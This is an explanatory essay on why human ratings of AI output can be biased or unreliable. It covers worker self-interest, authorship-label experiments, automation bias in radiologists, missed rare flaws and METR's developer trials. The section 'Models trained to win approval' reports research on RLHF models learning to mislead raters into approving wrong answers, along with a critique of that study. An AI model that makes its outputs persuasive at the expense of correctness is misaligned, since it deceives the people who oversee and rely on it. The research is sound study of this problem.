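METR did not tell its maintainers which changes came from AI models. At work, though, a programmer or translator who complains about a machine usually knows which work it did, and may lose income if it does well. They may therefore give a low rating because the work is flawed, because they know a machine produced it, or because they have a stake in the machine's failure.

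An experimenter can measure the effect of a machine label by showing the same work to two groups and telling only one that a machine made it. Any reliable difference in the ratings then comes from the label. The effect of a stake is harder to measure, because the experimenter has to keep the work and the label the same and change what the raters stand to lose. Hiding the source from raters removes the effect of the label and most of the effect of a stake, since a translator who wants the machine to fail cannot mark its work down without knowing or guessing which work is the machine's. So if an employer hides the source and the machine's ratings rise, either effect could be the reason.

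A reviewer who rates the same code lower after learning that a machine wrote it may not be prejudiced. Suppose the reviewer has learned that 30% of machine-written changes are flawed and 10% of human-written ones, and then notices something odd that is twice as common in flawed code as in sound code. The reviewer should put the chance of a flaw at 46% if a machine wrote the change and 18% if a person did, although the code is the same. Rejecting only the machine's change could be sensible. But that rejection partly reflects what the reviewer already believed, so it isn't entirely new evidence that machines write worse code.

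### Complaints without examples

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the listener cannot check it. Farrell and Rabin (1996) explain in *Cheap Talk* when such messages are informative. In their example, a company has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and only the applicant, Sally, knows her ability. If she would be happy only in the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie and the company can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, the company learns nothing from her claim that she has high ability.

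Most workers who complain about a machine share some of their employer's interests but not all. They want more human work than their employer does, but few would want the employer to scrap a machine that works perfectly, if only because the firm might lose its customers. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, found that in such cases the speaker can convey rough but not exact information, and that the message becomes more informative as the two parties' preferences become more similar.

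In an invented example, a manager has to decide how much of a translation machine's output people should check, from 0 (none) to 100 (all of it). At first the manager considers every level equally likely to be right. A translator knows the right level but earns money from checking, so wants a level 10 points higher. Each is worse off the further the decision is from the level they want.

The translator cannot simply report the right level, because the manager would expect an exaggeration of 10 points and subtract it, so the translator would add 20, and so on. But the translator can honestly choose between "fine" and "bad" if the manager responds to "fine" with 15 points of checking and to "bad" with 65. When the right level is 30, the translator wants 40, which is 25 points from either response. The translator therefore prefers to say "fine" when the right level is below 30 and "bad" when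 it is above 30. The manager's responses also make sense, because 15 is the average of the levels below 30 and 65 is the average of those above.

| Extra checking the translator wants | The most the manager can learn |
|---|---|
| 0 points | The exact level |
| 5 points | Whether it is below 13, from 13 to 47, or above 47 |
| 10 points | Whether it is below 30 or above 30 |
| 25 points or more | Nothing |

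If the translator can say only "fine" or "bad", the line between them is at 50 minus twice the extra checking the translator wants. At 25 extra points the line reaches zero, and from then on the translator would say "bad" whatever the truth. At 10 extra points the line is at 30, and "bad" covers a much wider range than "fine", so the manager learns less from a complaint than from an approval, as with the strict rater.

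The size of a worker's stake in the result matters more than whether the worker has one at all. A manager could reduce a translator's stake by promising the same income however much checking the machine's output turns out to need. The translator's judgment of quality would then deserve more weight.

The model assumes that the manager knows how big the gap is and that people ruthlessly pursue their own interests. Farrell and Rabin remark that real people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. They also point out that ignoring all cheap talk is never irrational in the theory's terms, although they find this absurd when the speaker has no reason to mislead.

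### Complaints with examples

A worker who attaches examples gives the listener something to check. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied a salesman who can hide facts about a product but cannot misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration. If the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the salesman ends up revealing everything that matters.

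Suppose a product has earned between one and four stars in a test, and the salesman can choose whether to show the result. A salesman with four stars will show them. A buyer who sees no result can therefore rule out four stars, which gives a salesman with three stars a reason to show those. The same reasoning then applies to two stars. Only a salesman with one star still has no reason to show the result, so the buyer assumes that a product with no result shown earned one star.

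A worker who dislikes a machine has a motive to find errors in its output. If such a translator checks ten agreed pages and shows the manager errors from three, the manager can assume that the other seven were acceptable, because a translator so keen to find fault would have shown any errors in those too.

A complaint without examples can therefore be evidence that the output is not worse. The invented workers whose complaint alone moved a listener from 50% to 60% complain without producing a confirmed list of defects in 20% of cases when the output is worse (90% minus 70%) and in 50% when it is not (60% minus 10%). If they have had every chance to collect examples and produce none, the listener's estimate that the output is worse should fall to 29%. But a translator who may not take a confidential contract out of the office, or who has no paid time to compile a list, reveals little by failing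 to produce one.

When there is a lot of work to judge, the listener sees only a selection. In a second version of his model, Milgrom lets the buyer take in only a few of the facts. The salesman shows the best ones, and the buyer assumes that every other fact is no better than the worst of those. Suppose a translator has read 100 machine translations and shows the manager the five worst. If the mildest of the five contains only a clumsy phrase, the other 95 contain nothing more serious, even if the worst has a dangerous mistake in a dosage. If all five are dangerous, the rest may be dangerous too. The manager can therefore learn more about the machine from the mildest defect on the list than from the worst one.

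To reason this way, the listener must know how many pieces the translator read. Milgrom leaves aside the case where the buyer doesn't know how many facts there are, and anyone reading an online list of translation disasters is in that position.

The model fits the seller of the machine even better, since it was originally about a salesman on commission. A buyer who watches a vendor demonstrate three good translations should assume that the machine's other translations are no better than the worst of the three. The model also applies to the hosiers who testified in July 1812 and said little about how long their stockings lasted, an omission that counts against them if they knew.

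The two models are extremes. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most theory of direct communication into these two kinds. In practice, a worker who makes up an example risks someone checking it and telling everyone, so even unchecked examples deserve more trust than complaints without examples.

### Physicians and advice labelled as AI

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) ran a label experiment with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant saw eight cases with an X-ray, a short history and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the advice, and for each participant six suggestions, chosen at random, were right and two were wrong.

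About half of the physicians read that the advice came from CHEST-AI, a well-trained AI model, and the rest that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both were described as having a record on par with experts. The physicians then rated the advice from 1 to 7 and gave their own diagnosis.

Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower when they thought it came from AI. The other physicians rated it about a fifth of a point lower, which could be due to chance. Radiologists were also much better at telling good advice from bad, rating wrong advice about a point below right advice, compared with 0.4 points for the other physicians. The AI label lowered radiologists' ratings of right and wrong advice by about the same amount. In signal detection terms, it made them stricter but not noticeably worse at telling the two apart.

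Gaube and colleagues' study does not establish that experts are more biased against AI than other people. It analysed the two groups separately, and the difference between their label effects is 0.31 points, with a standard error of about 0.22, so it could easily be chance. The difference in how well the groups separated right advice from wrong is about three and a half times its standard error, so it is much less likely to be chance.

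The "quality" rating was also only partly about the advice. Two of the four questions it averaged asked how much the physician trusted the source and whether they would consult it in future. A radiologist who thought a suggestion was excellent but preferred to ask a colleague next time would have given it a lower rating.

The label had no significant effect on the diagnoses. Radiologists did about 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians about 38% better, whatever the supposed source. Because physicians also followed bad advice from "Dr. Johnson", automation bias (accepting a machine's suggestion without enough checking) cannot fully explain their mistakes. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to influence decisions, or that the ratings did not reflect what the physicians really thought. So a radiologist who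 rates AI advice as worse may still act on it.

The same team repeated the experiment two years later with mostly the same cases and the same two descriptions. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave only correct advice this time, sometimes with arrows on the X-ray pointing to the problem. The abstract reports that physicians rated AI advice higher than human advice. The results do not support this, because the differences were tiny and went in opposite directions in the two groups.

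| | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 138 | 106 |
| Other physicians | 127 | 117 |
| Advice each physician saw | Six right, two wrong | All right |
| Effect of the AI label on radiologists' ratings | −0.53 | +0.02, possibly by chance |
| Effect on other physicians' ratings | −0.22, possibly by chance | −0.04, possibly by chance |
| Average rating of right advice without arrows, AI label | 4.96 | 5.28 |
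| Average rating of right advice without arrows, human label | 5.28 | 5.26 |

The last two rows suggest an explanation. Right advice from "Dr. Johnson" received almost the same rating in both studies, but right advice from "CHEST-AI" was rated lower in the first, where physicians also saw its mistakes. Gaube and colleagues connect this with other research in which people forgave a machine's errors less readily than a person's. If that is correct, practitioners who have watched a machine fail will also undervalue its good work. But the two studies used different people at different times, so something else may account for the difference. The team checked for differences in attitudes to AI and knowledge of it, and found none that explained the result.

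In the second study, radiologists who thought the advice came from AI were also 0.32 points more confident in their diagnoses, so an AI label does not always make people respond less favorably to advice.

### Stories and code under different labels

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one trivial story in 99 ways. They had GPT-4 write its own version in 30 of these styles, and used an English translation for Queneau's versions. Then 556 people and 13 AI models saw the versions in pairs and chose the one that better matched the style. Some saw no authorship labels, some saw true ones, and some saw them swapped.

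| Share of choices for the GPT-4 version | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |

People slightly preferred GPT-4's versions when they didn't know the source. The preference disappeared when the versions were labeled correctly and grew when the labels were swapped. The difference in preference between correct and swapped labels was 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for the models.

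AI models have no jobs to lose, so a label effect can arise without a stake in the result. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models learned human prejudices in training. An evaluator who uses AI models instead of human raters to avoid self-interest would still have to hide whether a person or a machine did the work, at least with models like these from 2025 or earlier.

The human label also named Queneau, so part of its effect on people may have come from respect for a famous author. The effect persisted when Haverals and Martin used plainer labels such as "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but they tested those only on the models.

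Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable effect of author labels on ratings of very short fiction. Each of 254 readers saw one of two 200-word stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, labeled with a human author's name, Claude's name or no name. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 4.72 under the human name, 4.52 under Claude's and 4.37 with no name. The study was too small to detect differences of this size. Each reader also saw only one story, and readers who see two labels side by side, as in the Queneau experiment, may be more inclined to compare the authors.

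The label did change how much effort readers thought the story took. They typically guessed 148 minutes of writing if they thought a person wrote it, and 6 minutes if they thought Claude did. Readers who guessed longer times also tended to enjoy the story more. Readers who disliked AI were more willing to recommend the story when it carried the human name, while those who liked AI showed no such preference. A label can therefore have little average effect in a mixed group and still matter in a trade where most people dislike AI.

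An experiment on code suggests that labels can also direct attention. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners while they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code before AI coding tools became common, but the researchers labeled some passages as written by an invented tool, CodeForgeAI. Each passage was labeled for only some of the participants.

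Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, up to 60% longer when the code was more complex. The length of their eye movements, which Khojah and colleagues used as a sign of thoroughness, hardly changed. The label included the supposed prompt and came with highlighting, either of which might draw attention to any code. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not count how many the participants found, so the experiment does not show whether the extra time helped.

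*A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024) suggests that knowing a machine did the work can help people find real flaws in it. Participants who knew that faulty code came from an AI model searched through it more, and were better at checking and repairing it, than those who did not know. Hiding the code's source would have made them worse judges of it. The study had only 28 participants, all students.

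Experiments have given mixed results on whether people accept fewer code changes when told a machine wrote them. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code change. Labelling the author as human or AI made no clear difference. In an older experiment, 37 students accepted machine-labelled changes slightly less often, but the supposed author was an automated repair tool that predated today's AI models.

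### What code reviewers say they do

Reviewers report much larger differences than these experiments found. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries matching questions about human-written and AI-written changes. Most of the practitioners had reviewed more than 20 AI-written pull requests.

| What reviewers said | Human-written changes | AI-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
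| Would approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Would approve once they can reason through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block a change if some doubt remained | 19.4% | 43.9% |

A comparison of each person's two answers shows that 64.9% trusted AI-written changes less, 24.3% trusted both kinds equally and 10.9% trusted AI-written changes more. Most (61.1%) also said they required more evidence before approving an AI-written change.

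These are stated attitudes, and reviewers may behave differently. In the eye-tracking experiment, 20 of the 32 participants said the label had not changed their criteria, but on average the group looked at labelled code for longer. The survey may also have attracted people with strong feelings about AI. The researchers emailed almost 3,900 developers and advertised on LinkedIn, so at most about 6% of the developers they emailed answered.

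Some of the reported caution has little to do with prejudice. Among the 158 respondents who explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve, 40.5% mentioned a lack of project knowledge and 29.7% the lack of an accountable author who could answer questions. A programmer who can explain a puzzling line saves the reviewer time, so it can be reasonable to treat identical code differently when nobody can explain it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers did not reject changes just because AI had written them. They wanted changes of limited size, evidence of testing and a person who would take responsibility. That paper also has 239 respondents from 31 countries, apparently the same people, so it is not independent confirmation.

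A complaint that nobody can explain the code concerns the cost of reviewing it. The code itself may be perfectly good.

### Whether fear of replacement lowers ratings

None of these experiments varied what the raters stood to lose, so there is little direct evidence that people who fear replacement give lower ratings. The first study of physicians offers at most weak evidence. Only the radiologists' ratings fell significantly, and radiologists have more to fear from software that reads X-rays than emergency physicians do. But the label's effect did not differ reliably between the two groups, and radiologists also have different training from other physicians. Two years later the effect had vanished, though radiologists presumably still had reasons to worry about their careers.

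The second study comes slightly closer, because it measured attitudes to AI with three statements, one of which was "AI poses a threat to my career." Physicians whose attitude was one point more positive rated the advice 0.13 points higher on average, on a seven-point scale. However, the attitude measure mixes fear for one's career with opinions about whether AI is good for society. The estimate also combines physicians who thought AI had given the advice with those who thought a radiologist had, so the difference may only reflect a tendency for cheerful people to give higher ratings.

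In the first study, the label effect remained when Gaube and colleagues controlled for attitudes to AI. This doesn't rule out self-interest, because physicians were randomly assigned one label or the other, so attitudes were already similar in both groups. A better analysis would test whether the label lowered ratings more among physicians who felt threatened. Researchers could also test self-interest directly by giving two groups of translators the same machine translations with the same label, and telling only one group that a client would use the ratings to decide whether to keep hiring them.

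A stake might also improve a rater's work. Someone who hopes to find faults has a reason to read carefully, and may catch faults that a rater with nothing at stake might skim past. If those faults are real and anyone can check them, the rater's motive helps the person weighing the judgment.

### Vendors, managers and paid raters

A motive to complain does not make a complaint false, and it should never make a listener believe the opposite. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the automated output is worse, and workers complain in 90% of cases when it is. If workers with no stake complain in 20% of cases when it is not worse, their complaint raises the probability to 82%. If a stake raises that 20% to 60%, a complaint still raises the probability from 50% to 60%. Even if workers complained equally often in both cases, the probability would stay at 50%, so it is a mistake to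 conclude that the machine must be good because the union dislikes it.

People who buy and sell automation also have a stake in how its output is rated. A vendor wants the sale, a manager who chose the machine wants it to have been a good choice, and an employer may want a reason to pay less. Goldman's figures on company-funded drug studies are a reason for caution about their judgments too. None of the label experiments tested vendors or managers, so the evidence on how far their stakes distort ratings of AI output is no better than the evidence on workers.

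Discounting only one side's judgment for bias can determine what a listener concludes. Suppose a manager would say that a machine works well in 90% of cases when its output is no worse, and in 70% when it is. Workers, as above, would complain in 90% of cases when the output is worse and in 60% when it isn't. In this case the workers complain and the manager says the machine works well. If the two judge independently, a listener who allows for both stakes raises the estimate that the output is worse only from 50% to 54%. If the listener instead dismisses the workers as biased but treats the manager as neutral, and so likely to praise a bad machine only 20% of the time, the estimate falls to 18%.

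A manager's admission that the machine does worse work is much more informative than a worker's complaint or a manager's praise. If managers admit this 30% of the time when the output is worse and 10% of the time when it is not, hearing the admission raises the probability that the output is worse from 50% to 75%.

When an AI developer pays raters, their incentives depend on the terms of the work. A fee for every fault encourages them to report trivial ones, and a developer that rehires only raters who like its model will get favorable ratings. Paying by the hour and hiding whether a person or a machine did the work, as in METR's study, reduce both problems. Professionals who rate AI work in their own field may have conflicting interests, since they want the next contract but may also be helping to improve a system that could take their other work.

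## Why experts pass flawed work

Raters may judge a machine's work too harshly because they have a stake in the outcome or because the work is labeled as machine-made. Experts also make the opposite mistake and approve work that is wrong, sometimes even while distrusting the machine. In a study by Gaube and colleagues, for example, wrong advice misled radiologists whether or not it was labeled as coming from a machine. An expert's approval is evidence of quality only if the expert would probably have objected to a flaw, and several common working conditions make that objection less likely.

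### When the machine answers first

In the 2023 paper *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured automation bias in 27 radiologists who each read 50 mammograms, or breast X-rays. Each image came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system, using the standard BI-RADS scale for reporting what a mammogram shows. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

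| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was right, experience made almost no difference. An employer who watched these radiologists only when the software worked well might conclude that beginners were as good as experienced readers. Dratsch told RSNA, the North American radiologists' society, that he was surprised to see even highly experienced radiologists affected.

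*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, cautions that the system was simulated, so the study measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice rather than how they work with a real tool. The radiologists in the study also saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the figures don't show how well they would have done alone.

Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) reports a larger experiment with 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each read eight chest X-rays with advice from another simulated assistant, which was right about six of the X-rays. Some physicians saw a box drawn around the suspicious area, while others saw a similar image from an earlier case. Physicians shown boxes diagnosed correctly 92.8% of the time when the advice was right and 23.6% when it was wrong. Those shown comparison images diagnosed correctly 85.3%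 of the time when the advice was right and 26.1% when it was wrong.

Over all eight cases, the physicians who saw boxes were therefore right about 75.5% of the time, compared with 75% for the assistant alone. They corrected some of its mistakes but overruled almost as many of its right answers.

The physicians' approval was weak evidence that a suggestion was right. Assuming that everyone who gave a wrong diagnosis after wrong advice had accepted the advice, the physicians who saw boxes approved 93% of the right suggestions and 76% of the wrong ones. If a suggestion has a 50% chance of being wrong, their approval lowers that chance only to 45%, whereas an objection raises it to 77%.

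In a more recent experiment, reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms alone and again six weeks later with a commercial tool that marked suspicious areas and gave each a score. The tool had missed the cancer in 14 cases. The median reader found 71% of these cancers alone but only 39% with the tool. Eye tracking showed that readers looked at slightly fewer places per second in these cases, 0.44 compared with 0.47. This difference is small compared with the drop of 32 percentage points in detection, so readers may also have looked at some cancers and dismissed them.

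The readers sometimes rejected the tool's marks. In the 14 normal cases where it raised a false alarm, they correctly called the case normal 39% of the time with the tool, up from 21% without it. A low score may have reassured them. In one normal case, the tool marked three areas but gave none a score above 35%. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without the tool, and only two did with it. These readers did the most harm when they trusted the tool after it failed to mark a cancer. A translator correcting a machine's draft faces a similar danger, because nothing in the draft shows where the machine left something out.

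Experts and machines can also miss the same flaws because those flaws are hard to see. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a system in which AI reads each mammogram first and a radiologist reads it second. The radiologists missed cancers in 45 of 1,760 readings, and the AI had also missed the cancer in 32 of those 45. The missed lesions were mostly small or subtle, so the overlap doesn't prove that the AI misled the radiologists. In the other 13 readings, the AI had found the cancer and the radiologist overruled it.

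Experience sometimes protects people more than it did in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without its help and 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable either way. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

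Even a person who sees the right answer may not act on it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists received wrong AI estimates of a patient's risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they had categorized the image correctly, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to fit the AI's estimate.

Even so, AI help can make experts more accurate. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists read lung samples with and without AI help. The help turned a wrong diagnosis into a right one in 477 of 5,264 readings and made the diagnosis less accurate in 32. Given about 15 corrections for every diagnosis made less accurate, a hospital could reasonably accept some automation bias, but it should not count the pathologists' agreement with the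 AI as independent evidence that the AI is right.

### Flaws that seldom occur

People miss a larger share of flaws when flaws are rare, even if no machine makes a suggestion. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 by having volunteers search for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that they did not use radiologists because radiologists could not spare the time to read thousands of images for one experiment. The volunteers missed a larger share of the tools when only 2% of the images contained one than when half did. They also raised fewer false alarms, which suggests that they had become less willing to report a tool.

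Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found the same pattern in experts at work. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms into the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists. Half of the 100 showed cancer, compared with about 1% of all the cases in the workload. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory session of about three hours.

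The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. They raised false alarms on 20% of the normal cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

From these figures, c, the measure of strictness, is −0.28 in the laboratory and +0.16 in the clinic, so the radiologists were less willing to flag a case when cancer was rare. Their discrimination, d', also seems to have been lower in the clinic (1.4) than in the laboratory (1.8), but 100 cases are too few to be sure. The two settings differed in more than how common cancer was. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, because radiologists should try harder when they believe a real patient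 is waiting.

This matters more as AI output improves. Suppose half of a machine's drafts are flawed, a new version cuts that to one in 100, and reviewers make errors at the same rates as these radiologists.

| Out of 1,000 drafts | Half are flawed | One in 100 is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed drafts | 500 | 10 |
| Flawed drafts that reviewers catch | 440 | 7 |
| Flawed drafts that reviewers pass | 60 | 3 |
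| Sound drafts that reviewers flag | 135 | 198 |
| Share of flags that are right | 77% | 3% |

The new version produces a fiftieth as many flawed drafts, but reviewers still pass a twentieth as many as before. An employer who counted only the flaws that reviewers caught would see a drop to about a sixtieth and overestimate the improvement. The reviewers' complaints also become much less reliable, although the reviewers are no less honest and are slower to complain. So few flaws are left to find that 97% of complaints are unfounded, which a manager might wrongly blame on the reviewers' self-interest.

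People are even more likely to miss very rare flaws. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players search for 78 kinds of forbidden item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The underlying study, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), found that detection was closely related to the logarithm of an item's frequency, so each tenfold fall in frequency lowered detection by about the same number of percentage points. If professional reviewers are similar, they will be worst at catching dangerous errors that occur once in a million words, and the lack of such errors in their reports is weak evidence that none exist.

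Adding reviewers does not always help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students classified pictures of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When the experimenters told them that only 10% were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. Taking the majority verdict of seven students increased the miss rate, because a majority vote amplifies whichever answer most people give. Voting reduced misses when cancerous cells were more common and the average student found more than half of them. The students had brief training, but experts who all rarely encounter flaws could also err in the same direction.

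An increase in the volume of work can outweigh an improvement in screening. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, AI triples the number of applications to a review agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half.

### Answers that sound sure

A confident tone can hide errors even from people who are looking for them. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave AI models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowd workers marked which answers contained factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves.

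| Tone of the answers | Crowd workers found a factual error in | The researchers found one in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

If every error the crowd workers marked was real, they caught a little over half of the faulty answers in the cautious group and about a tenth in the assertive group. The assertive answers were wrong more often but looked more accurate. Cautious answers contained fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers also knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their own marks are not strictly unbiased.

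A different group of crowd workers scored the answers for overall quality, and more assertive answers tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.68). In an earlier part of the study, a refusal to answer lowered the overall score most, while a factual error lowered it much less. An answer could therefore score well despite a factual error, the kind of flaw that matters most to someone who relies on the answer.

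Specialists should do better than crowd workers in their own fields, as professional translators did, because they may already know the right answer and not have to judge by tone. They lose this advantage outside their fields. A programmer who asks an AI model to summarise a software licence is no better able than the crowd workers to spot a confidently worded mistake about the law.

### Models trained to win approval

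Developers often train AI models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers adjust the first model so its outputs get high predicted ratings. If raters regularly overlook a certain kind of flaw, this process doesn't train the model to avoid it and may even reward it.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged the answers with the passage in front of them, and ten students experienced in Python judged the programs. None of the judges knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

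The table shows how often they approved a wrong output. It covers only questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with ratings predicted by a model built for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with ratings predicted by a general model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs became hardly any more correct. The raters were still making an effort, and those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the later versions and wrote slightly more tests for them.

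In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious faults in the training. The software had cut the passages so short that in about 87% of cases the model being trained could not have worked out the answer. The model that predicted the ratings did not receive the passage at all. As a result, the training could teach the model to be persuasive but not to be correct.

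Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for one of the three setups, using a newer model and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer became less correct as it gained predicted approval. When they truncated the passages again and kept the newer model, it learned little, but the original problem did not return. They did not repeat the experiment with human raters.

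The work of Chandna and colleagues greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. They still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in products trained on users' reactions. The result about the raters holds up better, because people approved more of the wrong outputs after training, whatever caused the outputs to change.

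A developer who trains a model on experts' complaints should therefore be cautious when the complaints stop, because the model may have lost only the flaws that experts notice.

### Minutes and money

Raters in Wen and colleagues' study had three minutes to judge each answer. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or a little under 4,000 words, which most people need about a quarter of an hour to read. Raters earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, so guessing at random would have earned an average of $2.25, three-quarters of what a perfect rater earned. These raters used their full three minutes, but such a pay scheme gives a less conscientious person little reason to.

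Hosking and colleagues paid raters 30 pence for scoring a pair of answers and 60 pence for checking a pair for errors. They report median pay of more than £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes checking two answers for several kinds of error. The instructions told raters to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, but looking up one or two claims would take up all of that time. One person could submit up to 200 ratings, which at that pace would mean about nine hours of error checking, long enough for their strictness to drift as factory inspectors' does during a shift.

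These were crowd workers, but any expert paid a fixed fee per item has similar incentives, since checking twice as carefully may halve their hourly income. METR avoided this by paying its maintainers by the hour. Wen and colleagues paid their programmers per item but made pay depend more on accuracy, with $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one.

A bonus for finding flaws has to grow as flaws become rarer. Suppose careful reading takes $2 worth of a rater's extra time per draft and always reveals a flaw that skimming would miss. If one draft in ten is flawed, a bonus of $20 per flaw covers the extra time. If one in 100 is flawed, the bonus has to be $200. *Flow-by-Flow* cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon that also implies that keeping supervisors vigilant costs more as AI becomes more accurate. But money may not be enough. In the laboratory searches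 that *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes, paying more for rare targets helped people find them, but the reward still had a weaker effect than how common the target was.

AI reviewers also respond to the cost of checking. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed AI-written summaries of company accounts and could look up the original figures. In almost every review it checked either everything or nothing, and it switched between the two near the point where the costs stated in the instructions made checking worthwhile. In all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. It therefore missed errors because it did not look, whereas some of the radiologists in the clinic presumably looked at a cancer and did not flag it.

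### Programmers who thought they were faster

Practitioners can overrate a tool even when they assess its benefit in their own work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial for METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, with 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers completed 246 real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI.

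Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but tasks had actually taken 19% longer with AI.

The trial measured speed, not quality, so it leaves open whether the programmers also overrated the code. But it does show that practitioners are not always biased against automation.

The slowdown itself may not hold for current tools, because the programmers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are several generations old. Even at the time, the result did not apply to everyone. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) found that 96 Google engineers finished a set task about 21% faster with AI, though with a wide margin of error.

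METR began a new trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 others, and published the results in February 2026. The original programmers now took an estimated 18% less time with AI and the new recruits 4% less, but either difference could be due to chance. METR considers these estimates of the time saved too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks for the same reason. One said it was painful to spend 20 hours on something AI could finish in two. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to do tasks without AI.

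Later estimates are higher but rely on weaker methods. In METR's survey of May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work, perhaps because they knew how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been. In July, METR's Kwa (2026) estimated that AI coding tools had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, based on an eightfold rise in the code the company merged per day. Some colleagues disagree. The estimate assumes that each line of code is as good as it was before 2025, and maintainers who complain about AI-written code dispute that.

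### Flaws beyond the rater's ability

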